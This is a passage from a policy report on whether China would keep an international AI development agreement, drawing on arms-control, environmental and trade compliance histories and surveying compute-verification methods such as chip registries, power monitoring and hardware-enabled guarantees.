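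Other scholars have simpler explanations for why dictatorships that torture sign treaties against it. Oona Hathaway argues that signing has almost no consequences for a dictator who controls the courts. James Vreeland points out that dictatorships with several parties torture more, since they have more open opponents, and that those parties push the government to sign. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that if signing had no consequences, gentle dictators would sign as readily as brutal ones, and opponents would have little reason to demand a useless treaty.

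Whichever account is right, signing this treaty is poor evidence of good intentions. That is less clearly true of an AI agreement. Other countries lose little when a dictator tortures his own citizens, so they rarely punish him for it. But an AI agreement would give America a direct interest in catching a Chinese breach.

### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Keeping the promise should have required little sacrifice, because President Richard Nixon had ended America's offensive programme in 1969 and Moscow had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But the convention provides for no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

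The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

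Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in their 2012 history of the programme that many people in it believed the United States was secretly doing the same. The scientists and officers also had budgets and careers to protect. Under the detection test, even a small gain was enough to make the breach worthwhile, because the chance of timely detection was close to zero.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

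The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a missile defence. The Soviet Union needed a new radar to cover a gap in its warning system. Building at legal sites in the far north would have been expensive because of the permafrost, so the Soviets built the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border.

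Each side relied on its own satellites to check compliance with the treaty, and a radar the size of a large building is hard to hide. American satellites found it in 1983, well before it could work. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. Washington stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

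Soviet officials built the radar even though it was almost certain to be discovered. They may have thought that the space-tracking excuse would be believed, or that America would not leave a useful treaty over one building, and America did stay. But early detection kept Moscow from gaining any military benefit from the breach, and the blocked negotiations eventually made the radar not worth keeping.

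### Missiles destroyed, then rebuilt

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles, but the treaty also removed American missiles from West Germany that could have hit Soviet targets within minutes.

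Downs and colleagues hesitate to count the INF Treaty as a deep promise. They argue that the Soviet political system was changing so much that earlier Soviet plans are a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaty. This is a fair objection to treating the treaty as proof that an ordinary autocracy will disarm.

However, while Mikhail Gorbachev's government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors, it continued its biological weapons programme in laboratories that nobody inspected. Former insiders say that Gorbachev himself approved plans for the work. Inspection is the obvious explanation for the difference, since the regime and the leader were the same in both cases, though Gorbachev may also have had less control over the weapons scientists than over the missile forces.

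The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States says Russia tested well beyond the 500-kilometre limit. Russia denies this and has accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. The treaty had also become less attractive to Moscow. By 2007, Vladimir Putin was complaining that it bound Russia and the United States while other countries, some near Russia, built the same kind of missile.

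The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. By then, according to American officials, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. American intelligence had detected the breach, but for years Russia suffered little for it. Under the detection test, a high chance of being caught does not deter a state if the punishment is small.

### What happened to Gaddafi

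In December 2003 the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi promised to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. He wanted an end to sanctions and isolation, and he had just watched America invade Iraq. American and British teams flew nuclear equipment and weapon designs out of the country within weeks, and international inspectors followed. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

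Gaddafi kept the nuclear part of the bargain, but the government that replaced him found a stock of chemical weapons that he had never declared. In March 2011, after he turned his army on an uprising, NATO countries began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal a way of disarming Libya before attacking it, and said that countries needed their own strength to keep the peace. This overstates the protection Libya gave up, because Gaddafi was years from a working bomb and the uprising would probably have happened anyway. But a dictator could still conclude from Libya that he should keep whatever deters his enemies. The Western governments had never promised to protect Gaddafi, and nobody could have made them keep such a promise if they had.

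China's nuclear weapons make it much less vulnerable than Libya was, but its leaders would give Libya's fate more weight if they came to believe they needed advanced AI to deter the United States.

### China on nuclear tests

China carried out its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium the next day. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so it is not in force. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China stopped with far less data. That is a real sacrifice for a country that has since been enlarging its arsenal.

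China's timing also fits the argument about selection. It kept testing for years after Russia and America had stopped, and signed only after finishing the series it wanted. A global network of seismic stations makes a large secret test very risky, but very small tests are harder to detect. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret explosive test in June 2020. Beijing denied it, and the organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On the public evidence, China has kept this promise for 30 years, at least for explosions large enough to detect.

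### China on trade

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to cut tariffs, rewrite laws and open parts of its economy. It did much of this quickly, cutting its average tariff from above 15 per cent to below 10 within about four years. When WTO panels later found some of its rules illegal, it changed many of them. In 2015, for example, it dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case.

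Critics reply that China often changed the rule but went on protecting its own companies. The legal scholar Timothy Webster calls this "paper compliance". In 2012, a WTO panel ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment cards, but no American card network won approval to process domestic payments until 2020. The American government also complains that China's subsidies and informal pressure on foreign companies defeat the purpose of its promises.

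Trade partners could at least retaliate. Downs and colleagues note that when governments agreed to deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement so that a losing country could no longer block a ruling by itself. That system has since weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

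China did worse on a numerical target. In January 2020 it agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only about 57 per cent of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the target was barely realistic even without it.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

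In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The United States said it didn't do this anyway, so the promise required little of it, but China would have to give up a cheap source of technology. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was openly considering sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

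The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall began in mid-2014, a year before the promise. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption at the time, and he may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private gain. Some of the remaining hackers probably also became better at hiding.

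By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. That December, prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. Beijing denied it. The agreement left room for argument because it did not ban spying for national security, and stolen aircraft designs can serve both an air force and a manufacturer. The threat of sanctions probably did reduce the theft, but only temporarily. The effect faded as the spying moved from the army to the ministry and relations with Washington got worse.

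### What separates kept promises from broken ones

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ban on germ weapons | Low | Almost none | Long secret breach |
| Soviet limits on radars | Moderate | Satellites | Breach, later reversed |
| INF Treaty to 2001 | High | Satellites and inspectors | Kept |
| INF Treaty after 2001 | Growing | Satellites and intelligence | Breach, by the American account |
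| Libyan disarmament | High | Inspectors | Mostly kept |
| Chinese halt to nuclear tests | Moderate | Seismic stations | Apparently kept |
| Chinese promises to the WTO | Varied | Trade partners and panels | Mixed |
| Chinese promise on cyber theft | Moderate | Investigations after the event | Partly kept, then broken by the American account |

How much a state had to give up is a poor guide to whether it kept its promise. The Soviet Union broke the least demanding promise for two decades and kept one of the most demanding. Whether anyone could check a promise is a better guide. States at least mostly kept every promise that had inspectors on site, and the worst failure was the one promise that nobody could check. But selection is a problem here too, because negotiators tend to get inspectors when both sides already want the deal. The rulers' intentions may therefore explain some of the compliance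 credited to inspection.

For an agreement to hold, a breach also had to have consequences. Satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Moscow gave it up because Washington withheld something Moscow wanted. Threatened sanctions seem to have had a similar effect on Chinese hacking for a while. The penalties for the Russian missile came too late to have any effect.

Reciprocity helped most when each side could watch the other give up weapons, as with the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty. The United States stopped making biological weapons first, but Soviet officials couldn't verify this and suspected a trick. Chinese officials might likewise disbelieve an American pause in AI that they couldn't check.

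Regime type matters on average, according to the statistical studies, but it can't explain why the same Soviet government treated agreements on missiles and biological weapons so differently. Whether China keeps a particular promise probably depends more on the promise's terms than on China being an autocracy.

Eight cases are too few to support a forecast, and these are famous partly because something went wrong. They also leave out undiscovered breaches, so the true record on hard-to-check promises is probably worse than the known one.

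The Soviet germ programme is a more worrying precedent for AI than the missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but a biological laboratory, like a data centre, can house both legitimate and forbidden work under a civilian name and with a fairly small staff.

None of these breaches offered Moscow or Beijing the decisive advantage that some people expect from AI, so the temptation to break an AI agreement could be greater. The other side would also have less time to respond. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it, and five years is about ten times the gap between Chinese and American AI laboratories.

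## Whether the central government can make its own officials and companies comply

The Soviet Union's missiles belonged to its armed forces, so Moscow could order their destruction and expect it to happen. Xi Jinping has less direct control over frontier AI. Private companies build most of China's leading models, in cities whose leaders want the investment. If he promised to limit these models and meant it, he would depend on people who might gain from breaking the limit and who control much of the information he receives.

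A central government that relies on officials and companies to carry out its policies faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. These agents want different things from the government and know more than it does about what they are doing. The best evidence on how often Chinese officials and companies evade the central government's demands comes from pollution control, because the government asked local officials to sacrifice growth and researchers could later measure what they did.

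### How the party promotes its officials

The superiors who decide Chinese officials' careers also set their targets. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) describes how provincial governors signed contracts with the central government to cut water pollution. The governors then set targets for city and county leaders and counted the results towards those leaders' promotions.

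Scholars disagree about how much economic growth helps Chinese officials win promotion. Using data from 1979 to 1995, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that ties to top leaders raised an official's rank in the party's Central Committee, but found no evidence that growth did. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan reported in 2018 that growth matters more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones, which may reconcile the two findings.

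The party also told its personnel departments in 2013 to stop ranking officials by growth alone. But local leaders have other reasons to want growth, since growing companies pay taxes and employ people.

The party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai, where several leading laboratories are based, normally sit on the Politburo, and their prospects depend heavily on Xi's favour. They would probably enforce a limit on AI that he clearly cared about. The leader of a poor inland city with a new data centre may be less likely to enforce it, because that leader has more to gain from growth and attracts less of Xi's attention.

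### What officials do when Beijing measures them

Before 2013, China's local environmental bureaus collected their own air pollution readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not check them. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it the data in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city switched. They looked at PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre wide, because the equipment that measured them stayed the same.

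Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, so the old reports had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the change separately for 74 cities and found significant under-reporting in 33. It was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, where cleaning the air would presumably have been hardest.

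In some places the cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of monitoring equipment with cotton gauze, and a court later jailed them. Between 2015 and mid-2017, stations in five large cities also tended to report lower levels of fine particles than nearby monitors at American diplomatic missions when the air was especially bad.

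Guojun He and colleagues studied whether officials changed companies' behavior as well as the reported data. China had placed its river monitoring stations mainly based on the depth, speed and width of the water. A station detects pollution from factories upstream but not from those downstream. In 2003, Beijing began linking local leaders' promotions to the readings, which gave them a reason to clean up factories just upstream of a station but little reason to clean up those just downstream.

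The researchers compared 17,726 industrial companies around 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. Polluters just upstream emitted at least 57 per cent less of the main water pollutant than those just downstream. They also produced at least 24 per cent less from the same labour, equipment and materials, largely because they had spent money on cleaning up. This difference in productivity appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries. It came mostly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion.

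These officials imposed heavy losses on local industry when their careers depended on it, which counts against the common view that China's local governments will always protect growth, whatever Beijing says. The central government wanted clean rivers, but officials imposed these losses only within a few kilometres of a monitor, so the water got cleaner at the places being measured.

Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) found a similar problem on the Yangtze in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*. Rules that targeted one pollutant gave companies little reason to cut others, and pushed polluting industry upstream to places with weaker enforcement. An AI limit that counted only training compute would likewise encourage developers to improve models in ways the count misses.

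### The banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that damage it. China joined in 1991 and received more money than any other country from the treaty's fund for developing members. By 2010 it had officially stopped making CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and insulating foam.

In May 2018 American and European scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2013. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent undercover investigators to China and found 18 companies in ten provinces using the gas to make foam (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

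In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to locate the source. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The table gives later estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, from NOAA (2021), the American government's atmospheric agency.

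| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Eastern China accounted for about half of the global increase, though the margins of error are wide. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because few stations monitor the other likely regions.

Beijing's own policies had probably helped cause the problem. In 2012 it tightened fire and energy standards for buildings, and from 2013 it began phasing out the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. Yang reports the EIA's explanation that the replacement became expensive and foam makers secretly went back to the banned CFC-11. China had only about 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and inspectors visited them often, but the foam industry had many small and medium-sized companies, which were much more expensive to police. Inspectors also had no routine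 way to test foam ingredients for CFC-11, which was supposed to have been eliminated.

China's first public response came at a treaty meeting in July 2018, where its delegation called the EIA's claims "baseless accusations" and said inspectors had found no evidence against nine of the 19 companies they had followed up. Within weeks, according to Dialogue Earth, the Chinese embassy in London admitted that one foam maker had used CFC-11 and that the authorities had found two illegal producers. At the next meeting, in November, China conceded that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

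The enforcement that followed was extensive. In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government says it inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and another 656 the following summer. It also kept inspectors on site every day, in two-week shifts, at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen below their level before the problem began.

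Inspectors never found production on the scale that the atmospheric data implied. They shut three hidden factories and seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at two of them, roughly what eastern China had been emitting every day. The other producers presumably stopped on their own when they saw the crackdown coming or could no longer get the raw material. Some may have stopped earlier, since NOAA's figures suggest that production began to fall during 2017 and 2018. The penalties were light. In the 2018 campaign, six companies paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000.

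There is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or wanted the breach, and the producers seem to have hidden from Chinese inspectors as well as from foreigners. But the government had some warning. China Daily reported that it uncovered 14 illegal CFC-11 cases from 2010 to mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes of the chemical. The government did not connect these cases to a much larger problem until foreigners measured CFC-11 in the air.

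The correction didn't extend to every chemical. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) reports that eastern China emitted substantially more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas covered by the same treaty, than official reports for 2020 to 2022 implied. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Beijing acted forcefully on the breach that had embarrassed it, but its reporting apparently still wasn't reliable in general.

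For AI, the most worrying part of this case is the delay. The illegal emissions continued for about five years before anyone exposed them, and Beijing then took about a year to bring them down. That was soon enough to prevent serious harm to the ozone layer, but an equally slow correction of an AI breach could come much too late.

### A few laboratories and many chip owners

China's local governments compete for AI companies much as they once competed for factories. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has built an industry around data centres. In March 2025 the developer Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. A city that owns part of an AI company would lose money if it enforced a safety limit on that company.

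In July 2025 Xi asked a meeting of officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste, not safety, but the question suggests that local governments were building more than the centre wanted.

It should help Beijing enforce a limit that perhaps ten Chinese companies can build models near the frontier, and that the central government knows who they are. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the limit in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent. If the limit also depended on 500 owners of large numbers of chips, each with the same chance of breaking it, at least one breach would be almost certain.

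This comparison exaggerates the danger from chip owners, since few of them have the staff or equipment to train a frontier model. They matter mainly because they could rent computing power to someone who can train one. Their decisions about whether to comply would also be linked. A shortage of permitted compute could tempt many data centres to break the rules at once, as a rise in the price of a legal chemical tempted many foam makers.

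A frontier training project is also harder to hide from the national government than a shed with one set of chemical equipment, because it needs expensive chips, a lot of electricity and skilled people whom rival companies know. Beijing could focus its monitoring on the laboratories and the largest data centres, as it did on the 16 carbon tetrachloride plants. This would work less well if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less compute, because there would be more places to watch.

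### A treaty plan tested against Chinese politics

In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. Countries would ban AI that improves other AI and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would have "adequate independence from political decision-making" and could stop training, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

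A critic who examined the plan in light of China's political economy argued that it would fail there in four ways. Regulators would give in to political pressure, local governments would shield their favourite laboratories, companies would find loopholes, and the central government itself might withdraw once it could make its own advanced chips. The critic thought the last would be the most serious. It is a version of the commitment problem, and better control over local officials would not help solve it.

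The critic is broadly right about regulators. China has no tradition of agencies that can overrule the party, and economic ministries helped to soften the 2023 rules on generative AI. But a Chinese regulator with no power to resist the party's leaders can still be very strong against a company. In one of the critic's examples, the cancelled share sale of Ant Group, financial regulators stopped one of the country's most powerful companies within days because the leadership wanted them to. If Xi supported a limit, the regulator's lack of independence would matter less than the critic suggests.

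The evidence for local interference is stronger. The critic says that local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors, and the pollution studies confirm that under-reporting was common. The same two provinces were at the centre of the CFC-11 case. But He and colleagues show that local leaders can also enforce rules strictly when a reliable measurement affects their chances of promotion. Beijing could therefore put compliance with an AI limit into the contracts that officials sign.

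Instead of independent regulators, the critic suggests building on the way China regulates civil nuclear power, where competent agencies work under the party and international inspectors provide some outside checking. This is worth taking seriously because the central government licenses every reactor, a handful of state-owned companies run them, and China has had no known major accident. The companies also obeyed when Beijing stopped approving new plants after Fukushima.

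Nuclear power is an easier case than AI, however. A company that runs a reactor badly can lose the reactor, whereas an AI company that ignores a limit may end up with a better product. A reactor is also a fixed building with a known purpose. International inspectors visit plants that China offers for inspection and check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material, so their work does not independently test China's safety regulators.

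Even in this sector, outsiders have had reason to question the regulator. In 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that helped build and service the Taishan plant in southern China, had warned the American government about a leak there. Framatome also claimed that the Chinese regulator had raised the radiation limits around the plant to keep it running. The regulator denied this, and about six weeks later the operator shut the reactor down for repairs. The damage was minor, but the dispute shows why a regulator's competence alone might not reassure a rival government.

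### Stopping a laboratory and knowing what it does

Others argue that Xi could halt a laboratory faster than an American president could, because a company in China has no independent court to protect it. The party also has members and committees inside large companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 per cent stake in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a seat on the subsidiary's board. Companies need approval or registration to offer many AI services to the public, and the government can withdraw that permission.

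Beijing has used this power over AI companies even when doing so hurt them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies were short of compute, but Beijing wanted them to rely more on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that the central government can make its leading developers give up something valuable. By contrast, an American president who ordered a laboratory to stop training would probably face a lawsuit within days, unless Congress had given him clear authority.

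The view that Beijing can make companies comply is probably right about a laboratory it already knows to be breaking the rules, but less convincing about whether it would discover violations. In many private companies the party secretary is also a senior manager, who may lose money or status by reporting a forbidden project. State shareholders have a similar conflict of interest. Licences for public services reveal little about a model that a company does not release. The American government has less power to command laboratories, but they are easier to sue, and their employees can talk to journalists, which sometimes exposes what regulators have missed.

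Beijing could narrow this gap. It could post its own technical staff in the main laboratories, rotate them before they grew too close to the company, and require data centres to report directly to the central government. The pollution record suggests these measures would work reasonably well. The party would also find them useful for other reasons, so they would be more likely to last. If China signed a limit and took no such measures, other governments could fairly suspect that it preferred not to know whether its laboratories were complying.

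Closer central control would not help if Beijing itself changed what it measured. In May 2026 The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics 'erased half' of emissions growth* reported that, according to climate researchers, the central government had altered how it calculates carbon intensity, the emissions behind each unit of economic output. The old figures implied a 14 per cent rise in China's emissions from 2020 to 2025, while the new ones implied 7 per cent. A government could make an AI limit meaningless in the same way if it could define for itself what counts as a frontier model.

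## What outsiders could check inside a closed state

Foreign scientists could detect China's illegal CFC-11 in the air, but a forbidden AI model leaves no such trace. The model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and its makers never have to release it. Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement therefore start with the computers used to train models.

### Why inspectors would count chips

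Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in large buildings with heavy power and cooling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that these chips are more practical to monitor than the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity and water have so many other uses that monitoring them would mean monitoring much of the economy. AI chips are specialised and hard to hide in large numbers, so inspectors can track them without prying into much else.

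Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but they doubt that it would reliably find smaller ones.

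Better algorithms weaken this approach. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 top chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors can't keep lowering the threshold to match, because a rule that covered tens of AI chips would also cover gaming graphics cards in shops and homes. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023.

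Developers can also spread training across several sites. Google trained its Gemini models in more than one data centre. A state that wanted to cheat could divide a large project among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would look unusual.

Large-scale inference, the computing done when a model is used, is even harder to police. A finished model can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and it can help design its successor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that inspectors could check that nobody is creating a new AI much more easily than they could check that existing AIs are not doing dangerous research. The commentary plays down this problem because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up such research substantially. AI agents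 have improved a lot since then, so this is less reassuring now.

### The weakest check sets the odds

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper draws on interviews with 18 experts, divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the state do the computing it declared? Did that computing follow the rules? Did the state use its declared data centres for anything else? Does it have undeclared data centres?

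A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap in inspections. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 20 per cent at hidden sites, a careful violator will build a hidden site, and the chance of detection will be about 20 per cent. Spending more on inspecting declared sites would not raise that chance.

Some promises need fewer checks than others. To verify a cap on how much compute a country owns, inspectors only need to confirm that it has no undeclared chips, because the cap doesn't depend on what the chips do. A promise to run certain safety tests requires proof that the tests took place. A ban on training certain models is much harder to verify, because inspectors have to account for nearly all of the country's large-scale computing.

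The table summarises the main methods. The lead times given in years come from Scher and Thiergart, who have low confidence in them and assume that governments act with the urgency America showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Method | What it measures | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Who owns which AI chips, and where | Under a year | Misses chips that owners don't report |
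| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are present | Under a year | Doesn't show what the chips do |
| Network monitoring | Data passing between chips or leaving a site | Simple limits feasible now, but full monitoring needs new hardware | Encryption and proprietary equipment |
| Power and other sensors | How hard the chips work | Under two years, with some access to code | Operators can disguise their work |
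| Rerunning declared work | Whether a sample gives the declared result | Possibly years | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Features built into chips | What each chip has run | Two to five years for new chips | The owner may defeat the security |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Soon | Loyalty and fear |
| National intelligence | Images, messages and human sources | In use now | Uncertain and hard to prove |

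### Checking the chips and their work

In the simplest system, each country declares its AI chips and inspectors check the identities of a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone moves chips between visits. Inspectors could then catch a company shipping chips to a secret site, but only if the chips had been declared. Companies have sold millions of chips without any central record. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is so wide that a first declaration from Beijing would be very hard to check.

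Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Users could still send questions to a model and receive text answers, but training across many groups would be impractical because the chips would have to exchange far more data than the slow connections could carry. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, the limit might also block legitimate services that use images or video, and it would fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

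Fuller network monitoring would record a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The most informative connections are often inside proprietary equipment, which manufacturers would have to redesign. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what a known cluster was doing but, as the paper acknowledges, would not help them find an undeclared one.

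Power meters are less intrusive. Training usually keeps chips busier than answering users' questions (inference) does, so the two draw different amounts of power. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference 20 per cent. A state could slow training down until it looked like inference, but at those rates the training would take twice as long. A six-month project would then take a year, leaving more time to discover it by other methods, so even a meter that a state can fool has some value.

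Inspectors could learn more by repeating some of the work. A developer would hand over records of a training run, and trusted computers would rerun random pieces of it to check whether the results matched. Inspectors would then add up the computing that the declared work accounted for. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 7.3 million chip-hours available in a month and its declared work accounts for 6.9 million. The missing 0.4 million chip-hours could run about 550 chips full time for the month, which is probably too few to matter at the frontier.

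However, the records would contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and there is no computing centre that both Washington and Beijing trust with them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two governments might have to build one in a neutral country. Both governments would also have to be confident that none of its hardware suppliers had installed a backdoor.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. The equipment could cost far more, because precise monitoring might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. If existing chips proved too insecure to report their own activity, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

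### Hardware that enforces the rules

Hardware could also enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip and monitors or restricts its work. A sealed enclosure protects both and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. For example, the processor might stop the chip from joining a cluster above an agreed size, or shut it down unless the parties periodically renewed its licence.

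Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a version for existing chips and fit it in one to three years. Building trust in it may take longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take a random sample from the production line and test it thoroughly. Testing one device in 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were. Sampling at that rate is a reasonable defence against a large secret training project, but it would do less to prevent the theft of a finished model, which might require only one compromised device.

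Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of states' payoffs to argue that agreements built on this hardware could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The model treats actions and outcomes as all-or-nothing, so it leaves out gradual cheating. The detection test in this report supports part of their argument. Hardware that only reports violations raises the chance of detection, while hardware that blocks them also lowers B, the ruler's gain from a breach. If blocking hardware reduced B from 10 points to 4 for the ruler with moderate gains and little fear of unsafe AI, his detection threshold would fall from 32 per cent to about 11 per cent. Leaving the agreement openly would also take longer, because a state would first have to unlock its chips or make new ones.

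All of this assumes that the state has no large stock of unlocked chips, and that the enclosure can withstand a government with physical possession of the chip, excellent laboratories and plenty of time. Chip protections have a poor record so far. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protections in 2024 alone.

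Beijing also has political reasons to object to a chip that foreigners can switch off. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed making exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Shared control over such chips might ease this fear, but a Chinese leader would still have to let rivals help decide what his country's computers could do.

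### When an inspection reveals too much

Governments have often failed to limit their weapons even when a deal would have saved both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the problem is monitoring. For a deal to work, a state must reveal enough for others to see that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states won't make a deal, even if both would have complied with one.

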